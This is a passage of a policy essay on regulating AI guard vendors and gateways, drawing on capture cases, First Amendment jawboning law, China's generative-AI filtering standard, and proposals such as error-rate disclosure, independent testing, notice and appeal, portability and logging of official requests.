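| Rules that require the product | A ministry makes every clinic buy a certified guard | The vendor got the ministry to drop a better alternative |
| Standards the vendor helps write | The official test covers what the vendor's classifier already does well | Drafts changed to suit the vendor without a safety reason |
| Staff who change sides | The official who wrote the rule takes a job with the vendor, or the reverse | The official favoured the vendor before or after moving |
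| Dependence on the vendor's data | The regulator knows only what vendors report about attacks and errors | The vendor chose the figures to mislead, and the rule followed them |

A standard for guard products could do a lot of damage without anyone noticing. If the official test covered only hate, violence and prompt injection, most vendors could pass it with the product they already sell, and a clinic using a certified product would still have no check on methotrexate doses.

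Dependence on data is probably the hardest problem to avoid, because a regulator knows little more than the clinic does about how often a guard is wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answer. Hiring from the industry would reduce this ignorance, but it creates a revolving door between regulators and vendors. A regulator that refused to hire former vendor employees would struggle to find people who know how guards fail.

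### Credit ratings

For most of the twentieth century, American financial regulators wrote private credit ratings into their rules. In 1936 they restricted banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. It recognised very few, and Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch came to dominate the business. A company that wanted to sell bonds to banks then needed a rating from one of them, whether or not investors found ratings useful.

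By then bond issuers were starting to pay for their own ratings, much as a clinic pays for the guard that is supposed to restrain it. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

The original rules don't meet the third part of the test for capture, because regulators adopted ratings largely to avoid judging bonds themselves. A regulator can apparently give an industry a captive market it didn't ask for. In 1995 a senior executive at Moody's even argued publicly against using ratings in regulation, saying it encouraged issuers to shop for the most generous agency.

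Ending regulators' dependence on credit ratings was harder. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules and exposed the rating agencies to more liability when a bond's prospectus quoted their ratings. The agencies refused to let prospectuses quote them. SEC rules required ratings in the prospectuses of many loan-backed bonds, so sales of new ones stalled, and the SEC waived the requirement within days. The agencies acted deliberately, and the policy changed in their favor. Whether this counts as capture depends on whether the extra liability was in the public interest, which economists and lawyers still dispute.

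Guard vendors could gain the same kind of power if a law made clinics use one of a few approved guards. A vendor that disliked a new liability rule could threaten to stop serving clinics, and the regulator would have to choose between waiving the rule and shutting down the clinics' chatbots.

### Thorn and the EU's scanning proposal

Thorn is an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. It also sells Safer, software that detects images of abuse. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order online services, including private messaging apps, to scan for such material. Thorn's *Protecting Children from Sexual Abuse* (2022) welcomed the proposal as "groundbreaking".

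Thorn had helped to shape the EU proposal. *The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance* (European Press Prize), an investigation by a group of journalists, reports that the responsible commissioner wrote to Thorn that it had "helped provide evidence that has served as the basis to draft this proposal". It describes Thorn as a potential main beneficiary if the EU made scanning compulsory. Customers for Thorn's Safer software already included Vimeo, Flickr and OpenAI, and the US Department of Homeland Security had spent $4.3 million on licences since 2018. Fortune (2023) reports that Thorn apparently spent over $630,000 on lobbying in 2022.

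Patrick Breyer, a German politician who campaigned against the proposal, says that two former officials of Europol, the EU's police agency, also joined Thorn. He quotes Thorn's view that searching people's encrypted messages could serve a purpose "much broader than one single crime". The EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, opened a conflict-of-interest inquiry, according to The European Conservative's *EU Ombudsman Probes ‘Conflict of Interest’ on Child Sexual Exploitation Policy*.

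Thorn replied that it makes no profit from Safer and still relies on donations. Thorn has no owners, so this is a fair answer to the charge that it wanted to enrich them, but it is a weaker response to the charge of a conflict of interest, because a non-profit can also want more customers, staff and influence.

EDRi, a European digital rights group, called the proposal "the product of the lobby of private corporations and law enforcement". Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the case is less clear:

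- People disagree honestly about the public interest here. Scanning could help rescue children, and it could also expose everyone's private messages. Breyer notes that experts quoted in the Commission's own assessment rated one recommended method "medium-low" for both privacy and security.
- The proposal moved towards compulsory scanning, but the politicians then moved it back. The European Parliament diluted it, and in November 2025 the member states' governments also settled on a version without compulsory scanning.
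- Thorn clearly acted to influence the proposal, but so did police forces and other children's charities, and the Commission may well have proposed much the same thing without Thorn. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Thorn believed the law would harm the public.

The record therefore shows real influence and a serious conflict of interest, but not capture. The journalists' published findings also led a parliamentary committee to ask for a briefing on which organisations had been involved, with "special attention" to Thorn and its partners. The Parliament's research service wrote the briefing (EPRS, 2023).

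### Evidence from AI policy

Research on regulatory capture in AI has mostly focused on the companies that build large models. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts held in early 2024. The experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. But most did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

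The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the counts measure expert opinion, not how often each channel changed a law. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviews are more useful for learning what the experts feared, mainly weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

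Unlike model developers, which usually save money when rules are removed, guard vendors gain customers from new rules. Capture by guard vendors would therefore look more like Stigler's version, in which regulators require too many purchases and approve too few sellers. One expert described companies trying to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the deployers. That shift would also benefit guard vendors, because deployers would need more guards. A company such as Google or Amazon, which sells both models and guards, could benefit twice.

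Public comments on proposed rules are one of the few channels of influence on regulators that outsiders can study directly. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can overwhelm regulators with information through comments alone.

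That is mildly reassuring, but the study counted only references. A guard vendor's most persuasive evidence would probably be a number from its own logs, such as how many attacks it stopped last month, and it could share that number in a private meeting without citing anything.

Outside China, there is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that gateway or guard vendors shaped AI laws or standards. In the clearest example, staff from Robust Intelligence, a guard vendor that Cisco bought in 2024, helped write a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on AI for the American standards agency NIST, which published an updated edition in March 2025. The taxonomy doesn't require anyone to buy a guard, and it is reasonable to consult people who defend against attacks professionally. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much more critical of industry influence, but it is about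 the largest AI companies.

The mergers among security companies also make influence harder to trace. A lobbying register might show that a firm with a hundred products had discussed "cybersecurity and AI" with Congress, but not whether it had asked for a rule on guards.

### Pressure from governments

Officials can also use a vendor's product for their own ends. The legal scholar Jack Balkin first set out the standard account of this in *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014). In old-school regulation, the state threatens the speaker with a fine or prison, while in new-school regulation, the state gets the companies that carry the speech to block it.

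*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) places governments at one corner, speakers at another and infrastructure companies at the third. These companies include search engines, payment firms and content delivery networks such as Cloudflare. Governments find them convenient to pressure because the companies are easier to locate than millions of anonymous speakers, have better filtering technology than most states, and want to keep doing business in the country.

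Balkin describes two dangers. One is collateral censorship, in which the state threatens company A to control what person B says. A has little stake in B's words, so it blocks anything that might cause trouble. The other resembles the old system of licensing printers. People need permission before they speak, and a clerk or an algorithm decides in private, without a hearing.

He also explains why the pressure tends to grow. A company builds better filters, partly because governments have asked for them. Officials notice what the filters can do and ask for more, and the company can no longer claim that their requests are technically impossible. A guard vendor can't make that claim even at the start, because it advertises that it can block any topic a customer describes in plain language, and it can send a new rule to every customer in an evening.

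Unlike most social media users, clinics that use a guard pay for it, and they will complain if it blocks questions about medicines. But they are unlikely to notice or care if it also blocks questions about a nurses' strike, so commercial pressure protects only the subjects that customers bought the chatbot to discuss.

### What American officials may not do

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a private vendor can usually block what it likes. But American courts have held for sixty years that officials can't avoid constitutional limits by getting a private company to censor for them.

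In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't punish anyone, but it mentioned in its notices that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer would visit to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, calling the arrangement a system of informal censorship.

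*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) arose after Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop processing payments for Backpage, a website that carried adverts for sex. Both companies cut it off within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop pressuring them, even though Visa said it hadn't felt threatened. Backpage was an unsympathetic plaintiff, and federal authorities seized the site in 2018, but the ruling was about what a sheriff may do with his official authority.

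The most recent of these cases is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. The NRA alleged that she had also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this allegation, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not threaten the companies. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's tone and power, whether the message mentioned consequences, and whether the company took it as a threat.

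Although the NRA won on the principle, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided a few weeks after the NRA's case, shows how hard it can be to establish standing, the legal right to bring a case. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials. The plaintiffs couldn't show that a particular official had caused the removal of their posts, or was likely to cause further removals soon. The NRA, by contrast, could name the official, the alleged threat and the company that had received it.

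Suppose a state health official emails a guard vendor to warn that its contract with public hospitals will come "under review" unless it blocks questions about the nurses' strike. That looks a lot like the threat alleged in NRA v. Vullo. The vendor could sue, but it might lose the contract if it did, and it can add the rule at no expense. The nurses' union would have a good claim if somebody leaked the email to it. A patient who asks whether her appointment is cancelled and gets a vague refusal would have almost no chance of winning a claim, because she would need to prove that an official, and not the vendor or the hospital, caused the refusal, and the people who know have strong reasons to keep quiet.

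The blocked words also may not be protected speech, because a model generated them. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. A free-speech claim would be safer if it relied on the patient's own question.

The rule against threats also allows legitimate requests. A medicines regulator can call a vendor about the methotrexate error and ask for a new rule that evening, because this is persuasion. If the regulator also hints that the vendor could lose its licence, the call could become unlawful. Vendors that want to stay on good terms with a regulator may comply even without a threat.

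### China's published rules for filtering

China has put many of its demands in writing. Its national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It applies to companies that offer AI to the public and supports the filing process many of them must complete before launch.

| Subject | Figure in the standard |
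|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000, with updates at least weekly |
| Test questions for the model's answers | At least 2,000, covering 31 kinds of risk |
| Answers free of those risks | At least 90% |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of permitted questions | At most 5% |

The 90% figure is in the main text, while the others are in a reference appendix on how to assess a service. The list of risks begins with subverting state power and harming the national image, and the standard sets a minimum of 200 keywords for each risk in that group. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on an earlier draft, calls political censorship the draft's bottom line. But the list also includes discrimination, privacy violations and, for services such as medical information, grossly inaccurate content, which would probably include a wrong dose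 of methotrexate.

Surprisingly, China's rules also limit how often a model may refuse permitted questions. A provider has to test its model on at least 300 questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, and the model fails if it refuses more than 15. Most companies outside China publish no comparable figure, let alone accept a limit.

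A 5% limit is still loose. If a service exactly met both limits and received a million questions, 1,000 of them forbidden, it would refuse 950 forbidden questions and 49,950 permitted ones. About 98% of its refusals would be mistakes even by the government's standards. Real services probably do better on ordinary traffic, because the test questions concentrate on sensitive subjects.

The standard specifies how many keywords a company should have but doesn't list them. A company that fears punishment will add anything that might cause offence to its list, which is an example of what Balkin calls collateral censorship. The limit on refusals restrains this overblocking only for subjects in the test, and the company writes its own test questions.

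Users may not notice when a message has been censored. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a man who used WeChat to send a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping's remarks on immortality. The message stayed on his computer but vanished from his phone, and his colleague never received it.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* argues that a model's training is too unreliable to meet such strict requirements, and studies the separate blocking that services add. The standard also covers models that run on a phone or laptop. The provider must include a keyword filter, keep safety logs and update the filter when the device goes online. The standard doesn't cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, because they aren't offering a service to the public.

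These requirements have created a market. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 filings, each of which can require a safety report of over 100 pages. Its reporter posed as a student start-up and asked vendors on the shopping site Taobao to prepare a filing. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000), and one promised a full refund if the regulator rejected it. Larger companies, including RealAI, Baidu and NetEase, sell testing and filtering. BotSmart offers to check a model's "ideological alignment". It forecasts that China's AI safety market will reach 242 billion yuan by 2028, but ChinaTalk doubts that figure.

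RealAI, Baidu and a NetEase company also appear on the standard's list of about forty drafting organisations. They helped write a standard that creates demand for what they sell, which covers two of the four routes to capture. The list also includes a police research institute, several universities and model developers such as DeepSeek, for which the standard is mostly a burden. Without earlier drafts showing what each organisation asked for, no one can tell whether the vendors changed anything in the standard.

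The state seems to have benefited more than the vendors from their relationship. The Communist Party wanted political censorship long before anyone sold it for chatbots, and private companies now do much of the work, which their customers pay for. The party has also entered the market through its newspaper, the *People's Daily*, which offers to sell companies its expertise in screening content, according to the *South China Morning Post*.

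## Rules that could make the layer accountable

China's standard supports censorship, but anyone can read it, and it limits how often a service may refuse a permitted question. Other countries could borrow both features. Lawmakers have roughly six ways to hold guard vendors to account, which differ mainly in who finds out when a guard makes a mistake.

The father whose toddler got into the tablets is a good test case. The guard wrongly blocked an answer that included the poison control number. Suppose he saw only a vague apology.

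### Publishing policies and error rates

A disclosure rule would require vendors to publish their categories, their over-blocking and under-blocking rates for each language and subject, and a notice whenever an update changes those rates. It would also let researchers test a hosted guard and publish the results, even if the vendor's contract forbids it. The rule would address mistakes that outsiders can't currently see.

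The EU already has similar rules for online intermediaries. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires most of them to report every year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Small companies are exempt from the yearly reports, and it is unclear whether guard vendors count as intermediaries.

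Publishing error rates adds little expense for a vendor that already tests its product, though testing properly in a dozen languages is expensive. The most likely failure is that a vendor will choose a test that makes its error rate look low, for example by leaving out messages from worried parents. The rule should therefore also require vendors to describe their tests and report the error rate at each setting customers can choose. Vendors could still keep exact thresholds and training examples secret.

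### Testing for both kinds of error

An independent tester has to limit both the harm a guard misses and the content it wrongly blocks, as China's standard does for refusals. Otherwise, a guard could pass by blocking everything or nothing, depending on which error the test counts.

The Chinese test is rather small. It lets a model refuse up to 15 of 300 permitted questions, so a model that refuses 6% of such questions overall would still pass more than a quarter of the time by luck. With 3,000 questions and the same 5% limit, it would pass only about 1% of the time. Software can send 3,000 questions in an afternoon, but getting pharmacists, parents and speakers of different dialects to write them is expensive.

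A vendor that knows the test questions can train its guard to pass. The standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation has companies update their question banks at least monthly, which helps, but each company maintains its own bank. An outside tester could keep its questions secret and replace some of them every month.

*What is Responsible AI?* (2025), from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, advises public agencies to test their AI systems before launch with Litmus, GovTech's testing service. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but only of large AI developers. Independent testing of guards would fail if the official test questions covered the wrong subjects, or if a vendor changed its filter the week after passing. Retesting after each major update would help catch such changes, but would slow the process somewhat.

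### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Some proposals would give companies protection in court if they pass an outside assessment. California's SB 813 began as one of these. Its March 2025 version would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these organisations would also have certified security vendors, which could have included companies that sell guards.

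The legislature then weakened the reward step by step. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's successive texts, which show the changes.

| Version | What an assessment would do for a company that someone sues |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Give it a defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| A later amendment | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise |
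| Final law, September 2026 | Count as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813* (2025) described the effect of the bill's first version as civil immunity. Under that version, a patient who took methotrexate every day on a certified chatbot's advice could have lost her case because of the certificate. The final law lets her argue that the auditor never tested for wrong doses.

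The final law is also voluntary, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state has another year to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". A verifier may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the company still chooses its verifier and can switch to a more lenient one next time, which was one of the problems with credit ratings.

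California has found it hard to go further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists several AI bills that lost their audit requirements before they passed and finds that the state had never enacted such a requirement. Trade groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed standards for audits or auditors. This is a reasonable objection to compulsory audits today and a reason to begin with a voluntary scheme. In *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation liked the original bill's voluntary approach but warned against deciding too early what companies should do and who should certify them.

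In the United States, section 230(c)(2) probably already protects guard vendors when they block too much, so the legal protection from a certificate would mainly cover them when they miss something, and the father would gain nothing. Congress could help him by attaching a condition to the existing immunity, for example that it covers only blocks the user can see. California can't do this because section 230 is a federal law.

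### Regulators that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose a more ambitious system. The government would decide what results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, while the government measured their results and withdrew the licences of those that fell short.

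A health ministry might require that guards wrongly block no more than 1% of ordinary medical questions and miss no more than 5% of dangerous doses. One private regulator might check samples of real messages, and another might run thousands of artificial ones. The ministry wouldn't need to know in advance which method was better, and it would supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

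Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulator might go easy on companies to win their business, and that a market with only two or three companies to regulate can't support competition among regulators. They worry most that governments won't pay for proper supervision. Their examples are credit rating agencies before 2008 and Boeing's 737 MAX, where American aviation officials relied too much on others to check the aircraft.

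There may be too few guard vendors to support a market of private regulators. Five regulators sharing the 17 tools in the Agent Security Index would have three or four each. There are many more deployers, such as clinics, banks and schools, so it would make more sense to require them to hire the regulators. But then a private regulator might supply the guard itself, since Hadfield and Clark want regulators to build technology that directly controls what companies do. The regulator would then also be the guard vendor, and the ministry would need someone else to test its guard.

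### Notice and appeal

The Digital Services Act gives people more rights when a platform removes a post than anyone has when a guard blocks a chatbot's answer. Under the Council of the EU's text, a hosting company must explain which rule the post broke and how to challenge the decision. Users of online platforms have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide complaints. They can also go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to reach a non-binding decision. Small platforms don't have to offer either kind of appeal.

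People used these rights to contest 165 million moderation decisions in the Act's first two years, and online platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. That isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong. Still, platforms corrected nearly 50 million decisions, many of which probably would have stood otherwise.

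The outside dispute bodies have had more trouble. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that one of them, User Rights, found 84.4% of the platform decisions it reviewed unjustified. Much of that figure reflects missing evidence. In 66% of its decisions on restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, User Rights lacked some of the information it needed, and in those cases it nearly always found for the user. Appeals Centre Europe, another dispute body, sided with the user in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. TikTok acted in line with User Rights' decisions almost 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in appeals.

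Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers only social media, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The father couldn't use a body like the Appeals Centre, because the clinic's chatbot isn't a platform where he publishes anything. A new rule could require the chatbot to display a message such as "A safety filter stopped this answer. If a child may have swallowed tablets, call poison control now", with a button for reporting a mistake.

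Giving the notice takes almost no work, but reviewing complaints takes more. A guard that wrongly flags 9,990 of a million requests would produce about 500 complaints if one person in twenty objected. A nurse who spent three minutes on each complaint would need 25 hours to read them all.

An appeal also needs evidence. The father can describe his question, but he never saw the blocked answer. The clinic could keep both for a week and delete them unless he complained, which would avoid storing every patient's messages for years. If the clinic deleted everything immediately, its reviewer would often have to guess, as the European dispute bodies do.

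### Making guards easy to replace

A portability rule would let the clinic change guards without changing its gateway or model. The vendor would have to let the clinic export its rules, settings and logs in a usable format, and the gateway would have to accept rival guards on fair terms. This would reduce the power a vendor gains when leaving is inconvenient, and make it easier to run a second guard alongside the first and compare them.

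The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch providers and take their data with them. It also bans most switching charges from January 2027. A hosted guard probably counts as a cloud service, but exported settings may be of little use to the new vendor because, as GovTech Singapore points out in its guide to guards, different products have their own categories of harm. The easiest thing for the clinic to take with it would be its own list of a few hundred questions, each marked with the right decision, which it could run through any guard.

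There is also a case for separating routing from filtering. In the 1980s, American Airlines ran a booking program that other airlines and travel agents used. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the program listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. A gateway that picks a model automatically could similarly favour its owner's models, and an owner that also sells a guard could make rival guards slower or harder to install.

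Banning companies from selling both gateways and guards would be excessive. The connection between two separate products can fail, and a small clinic may prefer one supplier. Requiring gateways to support outside guards would be much less disruptive, and LiteLLM already supports dozens. But the right to switch guards wouldn't by itself lead anyone to choose a better one. The debt-collection firm from earlier could use that right to find a guard that doesn't flag its threatening messages.

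### Open and public guards

An open guard lets the clinic inspect and run the software itself. In October 2025, OpenAI released a preview of one called gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy written in ordinary language and applies it to each message. A clinic could write, "Allow questions from parents whose child may have swallowed medicine", and test the change the same day. OpenAI says the model's licence permits commercial use.

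OpenAI developed the guard with ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety tools. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded ROOST with $27 million. On OpenAI's own test, the larger version of the guard scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The test gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer only if it is right on all of them, so the score isn't the share of ordinary decisions the guard gets right. The score does suggest that a clinic shouldn't give the guard a long list of rules and assume it will follow them all.

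OpenAI recommends the model where careful, explainable decisions matter more than speed. The clinic could therefore keep its fast guard and send only flagged messages to the slower one. In the earlier example of a million requests, the fast guard flagged 950 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. Suppose the second guard released 80% of those legitimate requests and, by mistake, 5% of the harmful ones. Wrong blocks would fall to about 2,000, and the two guards would still stop about 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests.

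Openness has limits. The clinic can change the written policy, but it can't see everything that shaped the model. OpenAI has also published safety policies for teenagers through ROOST, but acknowledges that they don't include all its internal rules. Someone must also keep an open guard up to date, and ROOST's founders include companies that sell AI models. If many clinics ran the same free guard, they could all block the same father.

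Singapore's government runs a guard, Sentinel, for its own agencies. Its product page, GovTech Singapore's *Sentinel*, was last updated in May 2025 and still calls the service a "proof of concept", but by that November GovTech was advising agencies to use it before deploying AI systems. Sentinel works with any model, and agencies can adjust its thresholds. It includes LionGuard, a filter for local content, whose second version, LionGuard 2, handles Singlish, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, reports that LionGuard 2 is open source, so a private clinic in Singapore could use it, although Sentinel itself is only for the public sector.

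A public guard makes sense for languages that commercial vendors neglect, and a government does not have to please paying customers. But taxpayers have to fund it, and officials can add a political rule without persuading any company. Such a rule matters less while the guard covers only the government's own chatbots. GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* also describes a platform that gives agencies approved commercial models with Sentinel built in. The platform is convenient, but it combines the routing and filtering that a portability rule would keep separate.

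### What each option does for the father

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Option | Who learns of the error | Who can correct it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published error rates | Researchers and buyers, usually as part of a percentage | The vendor | Months |
| Independent testing | The tester, if the test includes worried parents | The vendor | Before release, or after the next test |
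| Certification or a private regulator | The assessor, if it looks for such errors | The vendor, which risks losing its certificate or its regulator's approval | Months |
| Notice and appeal | The father at once, and the clinic when he complains | The clinic for its settings, the vendor for its classifier | Seconds for the notice, days for a correction |
| Portability | The clinic, if it compares two guards | The clinic, by switching | Days or weeks |
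| Open or public guard | Anyone who tests it | The clinic or the guard's maintainer | Hours or days after someone notices |

Only the notice helps this father, because it tells him to call poison control while that is still useful, and the other options help later parents. But notice does nothing for the patient who receives a wrong methotrexate dose, because the guard blocked nothing and she has no reason to complain, so testing is needed to find harm that the guard missed.

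### A rule for official requests

None of the six options would reliably show that a government was behind a block. A separate rule could require officials to put in writing any request that a vendor block or change something. The request would name the office and the subject, either cite a law or say that compliance is voluntary, and give an end date. The vendor would log the request, tell affected customers and publish it. A court could delay publication for a criminal investigation, but not indefinitely.

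A medicines regulator could still phone a vendor about the methotrexate error and get a new rule that evening, as long as it put the request in writing the next day. The nurses' union could find out that a health official had asked for a block on questions about its strike. The log would supply the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lacked, though it wouldn't change who has standing to sue in an American court.

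The Digital Services Act requires formal orders to remove illegal content to give reasons and a legal basis, and it requires intermediaries to report how many they receive. It has no equivalent rules for informal requests. According to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, so a register of legal orders would cover very few decisions. A platform that removed a post after an informal request from a ministry could also record that as enforcing its terms, though the figure doesn't show that this happens often.

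Complying with the rule would take very little work, because a vendor should receive few such requests. The rule would fail if officials kept making unlogged phone calls. Penalties should therefore apply to officials as well as vendors, and the law should protect employees who report such calls. A government that wants secret censorship won't pass such a rule, so the rule is most useful if adopted before anyone strongly wants to break it.

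### Where the rules get in each other's way

Certification can entrench larger vendors. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year. A vendor with 400 clinics paying $500 a month earns $2.4 million a year and would spend about 2% of that on certification. A start-up with ten clinics paying the same price earns $60,000 and would spend 83%. An exemption for small companies might also cover the vendor with 400 clinics, which could count as small under the EU's definition. It would be better to base the threshold on the number of people whose messages the guard checks. SB 813 reduces the burden in another way, by directing the state to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already done for similar rules.

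Audits can also increase surveillance. An auditor who wants to know whether the guard treated patients fairly would like to read their messages, and a vendor that expects an audit may keep every message. Testers can get most of the useful information by using artificial questions instead. Real messages are needed mainly for appeals and serious incidents, and in those cases the clinic can keep only the conversation in question.

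Disclosure can help attackers, and an open guard reveals much more to them than a published error rate does. A health ministry might therefore want an open guard for ordinary medical questions and a secret one for questions about biological weapons.

### Vendors, developers or deployers

Governments could regulate only the companies on either side of this layer. If the clinic is legally responsible for wrong answers and wrong blocks, it will look for a better guard. Developers and model providers can apply their own filters to everyone who uses their hosted models, including people who avoid gateways.

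That approach also avoids the difficulty of defining "AI gateway". A law on gateways might cover a hosted service with millions of users, a free program on a hospital's server and a few lines of code that a student wrote to switch between two models. Heavy legal duties could also push customers towards the free program, and outsiders would know even less about what it blocked.

But a small clinic can't test a guard in six languages or make a large vendor reveal its error rates, and it won't know that three other clinics have reported the same mistake. The vendor can run the tests, disclose the error rates and see the reports from all its customers, so it makes sense to give it a few narrow duties.

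| Duty | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users about blocks and hear complaints | The deployer | It deals with the user directly |
| Measure both kinds of error and announce updates | The guard vendor | It can do the work once for all its customers |
| Support outside guards and let customers export their settings | The gateway operator | It controls the connection |
| Filter for catastrophic misuse | The model provider | It can cover all hosted use of its models |
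| Log official requests | All of them | An official could approach any of them |

A vendor would have to notify the clinic's software when it blocked something, or the clinic couldn't tell the father. Most of the large products already send such a notice.

Hospitals and public agencies can act without a new law. A national health service could refuse to buy a guard unless the vendor published the guard's error rates and logged official requests. Small clinics could also use the published figures, but they would still need a law to get anything a vendor offered only to its largest customers.
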